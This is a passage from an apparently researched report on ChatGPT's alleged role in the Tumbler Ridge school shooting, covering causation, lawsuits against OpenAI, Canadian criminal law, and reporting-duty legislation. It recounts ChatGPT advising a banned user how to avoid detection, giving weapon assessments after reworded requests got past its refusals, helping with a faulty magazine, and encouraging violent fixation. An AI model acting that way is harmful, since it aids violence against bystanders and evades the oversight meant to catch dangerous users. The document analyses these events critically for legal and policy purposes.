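To show that the chatbot's advice contributed to the attack, investigators would need to establish that ChatGPT gave the shooter correct information, that she used it in the attack, and that it added to what she already knew or could easily have found. Follman's reports are good evidence that she received information, but there is little public evidence on the rest.

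The quoted reply about a crowded classroom probably contributed little to the attack. Vennavally-Rao reports that it concerned a shotgun, and the main weapon at the school was a rifle. The shooter used a shotgun at the house, but information about its effect in a classroom would hardly have helped her there. She also had enough experience with guns to know most of what was in the quoted sentences already.

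The help with 3D-printed parts is more likely to have mattered. According to the FBI, the rifle had a 3D-printed grip, so she had fitted at least one such part to a weapon she allegedly used. But the coverage of Follman's November report describes help with a magazine, and does not connect ChatGPT with the grip or establish whether she took a printed magazine to the school. The police could probably find out by comparing the weapons they recovered with the dates of her chats and the files on her devices.

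If she did use the magazine, ChatGPT's help in finding the magazine's fault could have made the attack deadlier. Mother Jones notes that gun failures have made some mass shootings less deadly. Without that help, she might well have attacked anyway with an ordinary magazine.

The shooter lit an explosive device and threw it into the school, where it damaged the library and a computer room. Follman reports that she had discussed homemade explosives with ChatGPT in the preceding months, and Judge Corley's ruling refers to guidance on making explosives or other weapons. If ChatGPT helped her build the device, that would be the most direct link yet between its replies and the attack. The 8 December release may not show whether it did, because the judge is withholding the passages most likely to answer that question.

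OpenAI might respond that the shooter could have found the same information elsewhere. It made this argument after a man who had asked ChatGPT about explosives blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The company said ChatGPT had provided information that was already public, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities.

Andrea Ringrose, a leading threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, gave Mother Jones the best answer to that argument. She said chatbots let vulnerable people create, in a few minutes, an action plan "that they otherwise would have been incapable of assembling themselves". That speed could be decisive for someone in a short crisis, who might otherwise calm down before finishing the research. It probably mattered less to the shooter, who had about eight months between the ban and the attack, some technical skill and, allegedly, a person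 to advise her.

### Did it strengthen her intention?

The best evidence would be a record of how determined she was at different times. If she repeatedly expressed doubts before talking to ChatGPT and was more committed afterwards, its replies would be a likely reason. Investigators may be able to reconstruct part of this record by arranging her ChatGPT conversations and Discord messages by date. That could show whether an idea came up first with the chatbot or with Bryant. Nobody has published such a comparison.

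The 30 lawsuits filed in September allege that ChatGPT "induced" the shooter to carry out the attack, according to a Guardian report on the website of Edelson, the victims' law firm. This implies that she would not otherwise have decided to do it. But her reported talk of shooting people may go back to 2023, and a person already drawn to violence is likely to seek out violent conversations. Her chats could have been a result of her intention, a cause of it, or both.

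The day before the attack, according to prosecutors, she told Bryant that she did not want to go ahead unless she knew "for certain" that someone would livestream it. This allegation suggests that she was not fully decided and could still have been influenced. ChatGPT might have been one influence, especially since Follman reports that the accounts contained talk of becoming notorious. But she allegedly asked for a livestream, and prosecutors say Bryant agreed to provide it.

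Specialists have seen chatbots encourage already dangerous people in other cases. Follman interviewed five threat assessment leaders in the United States and Canada for Mother Jones's April article. Ringrose described the problem as "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people who want validation also get easy access to research on weapons or on avoiding surveillance. A source with psychiatric expertise had seen troubling effects from chatbots in about half a dozen recent threat cases, most involving possible workplace violence. He said chatbots prolong conversations by collecting details about a person and reflecting that person's thoughts back.

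The same source said that technical information gives insecure people a feeling of power, which he called "intoxicating and reinforcing". If he is right, information can encourage someone even if it has no practical use. ChatGPT's casualty estimate may be an example.

These observations deserve some weight because they come from people with long experience of real threats, but they are weak evidence about this attack. The specialists spoke five months before Follman published the contents of the second account, and Ringrose was describing cases in general. Threat assessors also mostly see people who have already alarmed somebody. They are unlikely to meet a user who typed a violent fantasy and then lost interest, so their cases can't show how often chatbots make people more dangerous, less dangerous or neither.

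One of the practitioners similarly warned Follman that individual cases do not necessarily prove that the technology alone can cause violence, because a shooter's motives usually have several influences. OpenAI and other AI companies deny that their platforms cause harm.

Researchers could test part of the specialists' theory without involving anyone dangerous. They could ask volunteers to discuss a real grievance with either an agreeable chatbot or one that challenges them, and then measure how angry and certain each group is. If the agreeable chatbot had no effect even on ordinary anger, the theory would look much weaker, though the experiment could not show how a chatbot affects a would-be killer.

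### Did it take the place of people who might have intervened?

This would require evidence that the shooter had people she could have confided in and turned to ChatGPT instead. The time she spent with the chatbot is consistent with that, and so is Harrison Dupré's description of it as her "close confidant". But someone can have more than one, and if the prosecutors are right, she had a human confidant throughout the last months.

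Bryant alledgedly tried to talk the shooter out of the attack before agreeing to handle the livestream, and never contacted the police. So ChatGPT had not cut the shooter off from everyone, and someone who knew about the plan seems to have done part of what critics wish ChatGPT had done. She went ahead anyway. The chatbot's replies may still have done harm, because she might have listened if both Bryant and ChatGPT had urged her to stop.

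Her isolation also began before she could have used ChatGPT. When she left school at 14, she stopped seeing teachers and classmates every day, and they are among the people most likely to notice a teenager in trouble. Doctors and police officers dealt with her afterwards. Mother Jones quotes a Canadian commentator who wrote that mental-health services and law enforcement had failed the community "on multiple levels".

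A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. She may have shared thoughts with ChatGPT that she would otherwise have shared with someone more likely than Bryant to report her. She seems to have worried about being reported, since she allegedly asked whether Bryant would do it. The claim would be stronger if her medical records showed that she stopped treatment, or stopped talking openly to the people treating her, as her use of ChatGPT grew, though the two could also have had a common cause.

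The conversations also gave OpenAI a chance to warn the police, which it would not have had if she had kept her thoughts to herself. Mother Jones similarly writes that chatbots may have even greater potential than social media for spotting warning signs. If OpenAI had warned the police in June 2025, her use of ChatGPT might have made the attack less likely overall, despite the harmful replies.

### The Florida State University shooting

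In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused man had used ChatGPT extensively, and Bond reports that the state of Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. A local television station, WCTV, obtained the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT. Mother Jones describes what the station found, and the evidence is more precise than anything yet public about Tumbler Ridge.

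| | Florida State University | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the conversations** | Chat logs from a state's attorney's office | Portions of the logs that Follman reviewed |
| **Last reported exchange** | How to make a gun ready to fire, less than three minutes before the first shooting | When school shootings happen, at an unknown time on the day |
| **Other reported questions** | When the student union would be busiest; what happens to school shooters in court | Mass killing at a mall; an attack on a campus; a faulty magazine |
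| **When OpenAI identified the user** | After the attack | First account eight months before; second account after |

The Florida conversation is better evidence that ChatGPT can supply usable knowledge. The accused asked a practical question, ChatGPT answered it and offered to tailor the answer to a different model of gun, and the shooting began almost at once. The short interval makes it very likely that he asked in order to carry out the attack, though he might have worked out the answer himself or found it in a video without ChatGPT.

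It is much weaker evidence about intention. A man who asks how to fire a gun three minutes before a mass shooting has almost certainly already decided to attack. His earlier chats included suicidal thoughts and questions about school shooters, which resemble parts of the Tumbler Ridge conversations. Both have been common among mass shooters since long before chatbots existed, so the resemblance may have more to do with the attackers than with ChatGPT.

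Mother Jones mentions two other attackers who used ChatGPT: the Las Vegas bomber and a boy in Finland who stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in May 2025 after making hundreds of queries over nearly four months. With Florida and Tumbler Ridge, that makes four attacks in about 13 months.

Four cases can't show whether ChatGPT makes violence more common, because people found them by looking back through the attackers' chats. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users by April 2026, according to Mother Jones. If a third of the young adults in a country use it, roughly a third of that country's young attackers will probably have used it, even if it has no effect on violence.

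A chatbot's replies could raise the risk of violence even though most people who write to it about violence never hurt anyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people have long violent conversations with a chatbot in a year and ten of them go on to attack someone. If the replies had doubled the risk, five of those attacks would not have happened without them. The other 99,990 users would still have attacked no one, and an investigator studying any one of the ten attackers would struggle to tell whether that attack was among the five. The same difficulty arises in Tumbler Ridge, because nobody can compare the shooter with a version of herself who got different replies.

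### The coroner's inquest

British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest in March 2026, and it is the official inquiry best suited to weighing these influences together. According to JURIST, it will examine the events leading up to the shooting, possible systemic and procedural problems, and the part artificial intelligence played. An inquest in British Columbia is a public hearing in which a jury establishes the facts. The jury can recommend changes but cannot find anyone legally at fault.

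The coverage up to 5 December gives no date for the hearings. Coroners often wait for the police to finish, and in July the RCMP still described its investigation as "active and ongoing" (Hitchins, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation*). Bryant's trial may also produce evidence that the coroner's jury would want.

An inquest could hear from the doctors who treated the shooter and the officers who visited her home and handled the family's guns. The plaintiffs in the U.S. lawsuits have much less reason to explore that history, because it draws attention away from OpenAI. The coroner may have more trouble getting evidence from OpenAI, because a provincial summons would not normally bind its employees in California.

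## Can OpenAI be held responsible in court?

OpenAI could lose in civil court, but a criminal conviction looks very unlikely under current Canadian law. By November 2026 the company faced 41 lawsuits over the attack in a U.S. federal court in California, and coverage up to 5 December reports no ruling on whether any can go to trial. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of staying silent after its staff had reviewed the shooter's first account, and of running a chatbot that encouraged and helped her. The Follman article is mostly about what ChatGPT wrote, which matters a lot to the plaintiffs' chances because judges usually treat a failure to act more leniently than a harmful act.

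### The lawsuits

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Main claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April (seven suits) | Families of people killed or injured | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Negligence, including the failure to alert police; defective design; aiding and abetting |
| 2 September (30 suits) | People who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal | OpenAI and Altman | Similar claims, plus the allegation that public relations officials overruled the safety team |
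| 21 September (one suit) | The B.C. government | OpenAI | Negligence, centred on the failure to alert police |
| Date not reported | The local school district | OpenAI | Failure to alert police |

If the school district filed a single suit, these groups account for 39 of the 41. The coverage does not describe the other two.

The April plaintiffs make the broadest case. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* that they accuse the company of failing to tell the authorities and of supplying a defective chatbot that did not challenge the shooter or direct her to help. The province focuses on the June 2025 decision. It alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

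Mediation had failed before the September suits. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Premier David Eby said the 30 new cases resulted from OpenAI walking away from the process, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful. The coverage does not give OpenAI's reasons. The province also wanted the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that Niki Sharma, then attorney general, complained that the company would not give them to B.C. Suing gave the province a way to demand them, because each side in a U.S. civil case can require relevant documents from the other.

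OpenAI has asked the court to end the cases on two grounds. In September it filed dozens of motions arguing that they belong in British Columbia. On 18 November it argued that all 41 suits fail even if they stay in California. Judge Corley's order of 3 December to release the chat logs decides neither point, but she described ChatGPT's responses to the shooter as "a central issue in these cases", The Canadian Press reports. She evidently does not think the cases are only about OpenAI not calling the police.

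### California or British Columbia?

Where the case is heard could decide how much money is at stake. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the attack raises questions about B.C.'s police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records are in the province. The plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account worked in California. According to McIntyre, they also warned that under B.C.'s wrongful-death rules some families might recover little more than funeral costs.

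That warning is well founded. After a death, B.C. law mainly compensates relatives for lost financial support, which a 12-year-old seldom provides. For injured survivors, Canadian courts usually cap damages for pain and suffering, currently at a little under C$500,000, but the cap does not apply to lost earnings or the cost of care. U.S. juries can award far more.

OpenAI has argued the opposite in another Canadian case, a copyright lawsuit that news publishers filed in Ontario. The company wanted a U.S. court to hear that dispute, and it lost its appeal on 13 November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). The two positions aren't strictly inconsistent, since judges look at where the evidence and events are in each case. But they make it harder to believe that OpenAI's main concern in the Tumbler Ridge cases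 is respect for Canadian courts.

Moving the cases would also have a disadvantage for OpenAI, because the company now relies on the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which protects free speech but would not bind a judge in British Columbia. Winning on location would not clear OpenAI of wrongdoing either. U.S. judges who send a case abroad commonly require the defendant to accept the foreign court's authority, so the plaintiffs could sue again in B.C., though they would probably have much less to gain.

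### Silence after the flag

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Duty is the hardest part of the claim that OpenAI should have warned the police. Under California law, as in most of the English-speaking world, a person who learns that someone may be dangerous generally has no duty to warn anyone. The main exceptions are for defendants who helped create the danger and those who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim.

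Mark Stacey, who lost his wife in the school, relies on a special relationship between OpenAI and the shooter. In a filing on 29 October, McIntyre reports, Stacey cited the duty that California places on psychotherapists and argued that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the person under threat.

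OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist". That is true but may not defeat the claim, because California's courts have recognised special relationships outside medicine, such as the one between a university and its students in class. Stacey still has to show that talking to a chatbot about one's problems is enough like therapy. A therapist chooses to take on a patient and meets them repeatedly, whereas OpenAI provides the same service to hundreds of millions of people and its staff normally never see what they type.

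Even a real therapist might not have owed a duty to the people in Tumbler Ridge. California's legislature later made therapists liable for failing to protect others only when the patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. The published requests from the shooter's first account concern a shopping mall, and none names her school, her relatives or her town. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a threat to "real people", and if the full logs show who those people were, this part of the case could become much stronger.

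The plaintiffs could argue instead that OpenAI voluntarily took on a duty when it began scanning conversations and promised to report the dangerous ones. Courts sometimes hold people liable for carelessness in protective work they have started, but generally only if the carelessness increased the danger or someone relied on the work. It is hard to see how families in a small Canadian town relied on OpenAI's monitoring. Liability on this basis could also give companies a reason to monitor less, since they could avoid the duty by not scanning conversations.

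Plaintiffs in a civil trial must also prove causation, which here means showing that a call to the police would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Sharma's government asserted when it sued that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", but that is a weaker claim than the law requires. If jurors thought a warning had a 40% chance of stopping the shooter, they would have to find for OpenAI on this claim, even if they believed any decent company would have called. OpenAI will surely mention that the police already knew the household and had returned guns to it.

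OpenAI will find it harder to argue that privacy law prevented it from disclosing the shooter's messages. It cited the U.S. Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages, as a reason to keep the logs sealed, but Corley ruled that it had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Even if it does apply, the act has an exception for emergencies.

### What the chatbot wrote

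The plaintiffs would not need to show a special relationship if OpenAI's own product made the shooter more dangerous. California's Supreme Court explained in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that a defendant who did not contribute to a danger usually has no duty to protect people from it, but one whose own conduct created the risk owes them ordinary care. Someone who hands car keys to a drunk stranger, for example, has helped create the risk that the stranger will hurt someone.

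The Follman article is important to the lawsuits because it quotes specific replies from ChatGPT. In April the plaintiffs could describe the chatbot's behaviour only in general terms. According to Brumfiel, one complaint says that OpenAI built it to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". In the replies Follman quotes, ChatGPT tells a banned user how to avoid another flag, assesses a weapon after first refusing, and helps with a faulty magazine. If the logs confirm these quotations, the plaintiffs can put them before a jury. A lawyer would find it much easier to argue that OpenAI's product gave this help than that its managers should have called the police in another country.

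The advice on avoiding flags also connects the two accusations. OpenAI says it did not know about the second account before the attack. That defence would be much weaker if ChatGPT had advised the user on how to avoid detection and the advice had worked. To show that it worked, the plaintiffs will need OpenAI's internal records as well as the logs.

#### Defective design

In a product liability claim, the plaintiffs don't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI was careless. California juries can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. They can also award damages to bystanders, which matters because the people who died were not using ChatGPT.

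The plaintiffs' hardest step is showing that ChatGPT's replies are part of a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The federal appeals court that covers California refused to treat the book's contents as a product because it did not want to make publishers strictly liable for ideas. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot's sentences are similar to a book's contents. The plaintiffs can answer that they object to the chatbot's design, particularly its tendency to agree with users and to answer reworded requests, and that a chatbot, unlike a book, adapts to each user. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's test could also help them, because Claude's higher refusal rate suggests that a safer design was feasible.

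The April plaintiffs also blame a specific model, GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default when OpenAI banned the first account. In August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default, although paying users could soon go back to GPT-4o. If GPT-5 generated the worst replies on the second account, the plaintiffs will have to amend their complaints or show that both models had the same fault.

#### Aiding and abetting

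The claim that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting is probably the weakest. Aiding and abetting means knowingly and substantially helping someone else do wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group's supporters use their services. The justices found that the companies had treated those users like everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack.

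ChatGPT's replies to the shooter were more personal than a platform's hosting of a terrorist's video, because ChatGPT composed answers to the shooter's questions. But the plaintiffs still need to show that someone at OpenAI knew of the plan. What employees read in the shooter's first account apparently included no specific plan, and nobody at the company is known to have read the second account before the attack. A judge would therefore have to accept that text processed by a chatbot counts as the company's knowledge. OpenAI would then be treated as knowing everything that hundreds of millions of people type.

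### The free-speech defence

OpenAI argues that conversations with AI chatbots deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games. U.S. courts have often rejected claims that blame violence on entertainment. After a boy killed three students at a Kentucky high school in 1997, the victims' parents sued the makers of games and a film he had enjoyed. A federal appeals court ruled against the parents in *James v. Meow Media* (2002), partly because the companies could not reasonably have foreseen the shooting.

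Courts have given practical instructions less protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another federal appeals court allowed victims' families to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed it. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, and it trains its models to refuse to help with crimes.

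These cases suggest that courts would treat the kinds of reply Follman describes differently. Violent stories written with the shooter have the strongest claim to First Amendment protection because they are closest to fiction. Help with a real, faulty gun part is much less like fiction, so its claim is weaker. Praise falls somewhere between, because the amendment protects much repugnant encouragement unless the speaker intends to cause imminent violence and is likely to do so.

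Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. The leading ruling comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that helped represent the family, called the decision "truly historic" and stressed that the judge had treated the chatbot as a product.

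The ruling helps the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs less than that description implies. Conway did not decide that chatbot output can never be speech, and her ruling does not bind a judge in California. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, calls her analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. Brumfiel reported in April that the case was in settlement talks, so a higher court may never review the ruling.

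OpenAI could still be liable even if a court treated the replies as speech. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the law professor Mary Anne Franks notes that the Constitution leaves some speech unprotected and that some states make it a crime to tell a person to commit suicide. The article also gives the opposing view that creators should not have to fear liability because of "a tiny fraction of the audience". That worry is reasonable for a novel, whose author cannot know who is reading, but weaker for a chatbot that writes each reply for one person, especially after that person has described being banned for violent material.

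Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, rejects treating chatbots as defective products and told Brumfiel that the question is how far the law should regulate speech. He also fears that strict rules would make chatbots less useful to people who need them. His objection applies mainly to claims about ChatGPT's replies. Free speech is a weak defence against the claim about silence, which concerns what OpenAI's managers failed to do after a warning from their own staff. OpenAI therefore needs a separate defence against each claim, and the case can continue if any one of those defences fails.

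### Section 230, misuse and causation

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents U.S. courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people can rarely sue a social network over a user's post. The law fits chatbots poorly because, as Semafor explains, the AI company's own servers produce the messages. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was "even the right framework".

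OpenAI has nevertheless invoked Section 230 against a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025). The Daily Journal states that the defence does not apply to AI companies in wrongful-death cases, but the law is less certain than that. Coverage of OpenAI's Tumbler Ridge motions mentions free speech and the lack of a duty to warn, but not Section 230.

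The law might not bar the claim about silence, although it might seem to fit that claim better because the shooter wrote the messages that OpenAI's staff read. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the appeals court that covers California allowed a woman to sue a modelling website for failing to warn her about two men who used it to find victims. Her claim did not depend on treating the site as a publisher. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can make the same argument about OpenAI's failure to call the RCMP.

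Lawyers have also gotten around Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable on that basis for a young woman's addiction to social media, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. The verdict shows that jurors will accept this argument against a large technology company, but its relevance to the Tumbler Ridge shooting is limited because the plaintiff had used the products herself and no third person committed a crime.

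In the Raine case, OpenAI also blamed "misuse" of ChatGPT, including bypassing its protective measures. It could make the same argument about the shooter, who reworded requests after ChatGPT had refused them and opened a second account after a ban. But misuse defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI foresaw both kinds, since it trains its models to resist rewording and runs a system to catch banned users who return.

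The company's causation defence is stronger. Goldman told Brumfiel that what leads a person to commit an atrocity "is often not clear", and the shooter had other influences, other weapons and allegedly an accomplice. In California, the plaintiffs have to prove only that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor, not that ChatGPT was the sole cause, and another person's crime does not automatically free the defendant if it was foreseeable. But they must connect particular replies to what happened at the house or the school, and the published evidence does not yet do that. If the passages Corley is withholding show that ChatGPT helped with the explosive device, the families of those killed by gunfire would still have to explain how that help contributed to their losses.

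Few other cases test this problem. NPR counted more than 30 lawsuits over chatbot users before September, Bond reports, and many of the best known concern users who killed themselves. In one exception, a man killed his mother and then himself. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) notes that in April 2026 a federal judge in California let his estate's suit against OpenAI continue alongside a state case brought by the mother's estate. The ruling concerned whether the two cases could run at once, so it gives little indication of who will win.

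The Florida State University shooting is a closer comparison. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one woman's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow suing over the same attack argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit. OpenAI's claim of ignorance is more convincing in Florida than in the Tumbler Ridge case because it identified the Florida user only after the shooting. But the Florida plaintiffs can argue causation more easily than the Tumbler Ridge families can, since ChatGPT answered a practical question about a gun just before the Florida shooting began.

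### Could OpenAI face criminal charges in Canada?

After Mother Jones published the Follman article, Sharma asked for changes to the Criminal Code, which only the federal Parliament can amend. Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, would not discuss the details of the account. Eby called for charges if the reporting was accurate, but he cannot order a prosecution. In British Columbia, the police recommend charges, and prosecutors approve them only if they see a substantial likelihood of conviction and a public interest in going ahead. The coverage up to 5 December reports no charge against OpenAI in Canada.

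The offence that best matches Follman's description is counselling, which in Canadian law includes procuring, soliciting or inciting a crime. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the test in *R. v. Hamilton* (2005), about a man who sold files online that included instructions for making bombs and breaking into houses. Prosecutors must prove that the accused deliberately encouraged or actively induced a crime, and either intended it to happen or knew of an unjustified risk that it was likely to happen as a result. The court upheld Hamilton's acquittals on the bomb and burglary charges and ordered a new trial only on the charge of counselling fraud.

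Some of ChatGPT's reported replies might meet the first requirement if a human had written them. Telling someone to keep being "twisted" but to be clever about it sounds like encouragement, though perhaps of violent writing rather than violence. Counselling a crime can be an offence even if nobody commits it, so prosecutors could in principle use an exchange about a campus attack that never took place, without having to link it to Tumbler Ridge.

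The main obstacle to convicting OpenAI of a crime is the requirement of a guilty mind. ChatGPT cannot commit an offence because it is not a person in law. The Criminal Code does count organisations as persons, so OpenAI can commit an offence, but only through the people who work for it. Parliament rewrote these rules in 2003, after nobody was convicted over the 1992 explosion that killed 26 miners at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia. For a crime that requires intent or knowledge, a senior officer must normally have taken part in the offence, directed others to commit it, or known that a representative of the company was committing it and failed to take all reasonable steps to stop it. The officer must also have meant, at least partly, to benefit the company.

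Prosecutors would need one senior person at OpenAI who both knew what ChatGPT was telling the shooter and let it continue. Nothing published about OpenAI points to such a person. Its leaders knew about the shooter's first account in June 2025 and decided not to call the police, but that is not the same as encouraging a murder. ChatGPT's messages on the second account were much more incriminating, but OpenAI says no one at the company had seen them.

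Criminal negligence causing death looks only slightly more promising. It requires "wanton or reckless disregard" for other people's lives, but not an intention to kill. The Westray reforms allow a court to combine the conduct of several employees, even if none of them was guilty alone, but prosecutors must also show that the senior officer responsible fell markedly short of the care needed to prevent the offence. A failure to act counts only where the law imposed a duty to act, and it is doubtful that any law required OpenAI to report the shooter. A prosecutor could instead accuse the company of recklessly operating a dangerous chatbot, but would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the chatbot contributed significantly to the deaths. The evidence for this is the same thin evidence available to the civil plaintiffs, who face a much lower standard of proof.

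A conviction would lead to a fine, because a company cannot be imprisoned, and the fine for a serious offence has no fixed maximum. Sharma's proposed changes would not make a conviction more likely in this case, because Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms forbids convicting anyone of something that was not an offence when they did it. Parliament could make companies liable for their chatbots' future advice, perhaps by creating an offence of failing to take reasonable precautions, but it could not apply that law to replies written before February 2026.

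### Florida's two cases

Florida is pursuing OpenAI under both civil and criminal law. Its June lawsuit was the first against the company by a U.S. state. Bond reports that Florida accuses OpenAI and Altman of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous while marketing it as safe and reliable, including for children. Because this claim concerns what OpenAI told its customers, the state may be able to win some of what it wants without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. B.C.'s case, by contrast, concerns one attack and a decision made eight months before it.

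Florida's attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation into OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, and Bond described the investigation as still under way in early September. Florida law treats a person who aids or counsels a crime as if that person had committed it. U.S. law also generally makes it easier than Canadian law does to hold a company responsible for the acts of employees below its senior ranks, although the rules vary by state. But Florida prosecutors would still have to find someone at OpenAI who had the necessary intent. That may be even harder than in the Tumbler Ridge case, where staff had at least read the first account before the attack.

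## Should AI companies have to report violent conversations to the police?

A duty to report threats that a company's own staff have read and judged serious would probably do more good than harm. A duty to search every conversation for threats is much harder to defend, because almost everyone reported to the police as a result would be harmless. Canada imposes neither duty. A federal bill now before a House of Commons committee would have a new regulator advise companies on when to call the RCMP, but would not require them to call.

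### The law now

No Canadian statute specifically requires an AI company to report a user who seems to be planning violence. The federal privacy act for businesses does allow a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. OpenAI's referrals are therefore voluntary, and the company writes its own criteria for them.

Internet services in Canada must report child sexual abuse material that they become aware of, and supporters of a wider duty can cite this as a precedent. But a reviewer can usually tell that an abuse image is illegal by looking at it, whereas a violent conversation is usually legal and the reviewer has to predict what the person will do next.

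Global News reports that two earlier federal bills, one on AI and one on online harms, died in Parliament before the 2025 election. The AI bill would have made companies monitor their systems for misuse. The Logic reports that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, has promised not to bring it back. He was also wary of legislating quickly after the attack, saying "Hard cases make bad laws" in Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*.

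### Owen and Hayes's proposal

Two weeks after the attack, Owen and Hayes (2026), researchers at McGill University, sent Solomon and the culture minister, Marc Miller, a memo titled *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. They argued that chatbots carry many of the same risks as social media and operate with even less transparency. They wanted the government to revive the online harms bill and include chatbots in it. Companies would have to assess the risks of their products, publish plans to reduce those risks and design for children's safety, and an independent regulator could penalise companies that didn't.

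Their best argument is that, with such a regulator in place, the government would already have known how OpenAI flagged conversations, when it called the police and how it handled cases in other countries, because OpenAI would have had to disclose this. Instead, ministers learned about the June 2025 decision from the press.

Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes did not want mandatory police reporting to be the centre of the law. They warned that a reporting requirement would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily with Charter protections", and that it would take effect only when harm was already close. They thought OpenAI's worry about police turning up unannounced at a young person's door was not entirely unreasonable, but they objected to a company settling the matter alone.

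It is less clear that their regulator would have changed the outcome. "Credible and imminent" sounds like a sensible standard, and a regulator might well have approved it before February 2026. But publishing the standard would at least have given threat assessors a chance to point out that many attackers plan for months.

### What Bill C-34 would do

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It follows much of the McGill proposal, including a Digital Safety Commission with authority over large chatbots. The first-reading text, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), deals with the police in two places.

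First, the Commission must issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Suspicion of a risk is a low standard, and the bill does not require the danger to be imminent. The Commission could write narrower guidelines. Before issuing any, it would have to consult the RCMP and the federal Privacy Commissioner.

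Second, each company must file a safety plan that sets out its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, the number of times it did so and the agencies it notified. The words "if any" imply that a company could comply without having criteria. The counts would still be useful, because OpenAI has not committed to publishing its referrals by country. But they would include only the referrals a company made, so they would not have shown OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to notify the police.

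*Four things to watch out for in the Digital Safety Act*, from McGill's Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy, proposes filling that gap with a narrow channel through which companies must report their own safety decisions. If such a channel had existed in the summer of 2025 and covered bans for violence, the regulator could have asked OpenAI why it had closed an account over gun violence and told nobody.

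The bill's rules on chatbot replies are more relevant to the second account. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies must also reduce the risk that a chatbot will encourage such acts. The maximum penalty for a violation is $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Much would depend on what counts as expressing an intention. The shooter reportedly asked for scenarios, and a company could argue that asking for a scenario doesn't express an intention to act.

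The bill also lets a company's employees complain to the Commission in confidence, but only "a person in Canada" can make a submission. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI say nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account worked in California, so this rule would probably have excluded most of the OpenAI staff who wanted to call the police.

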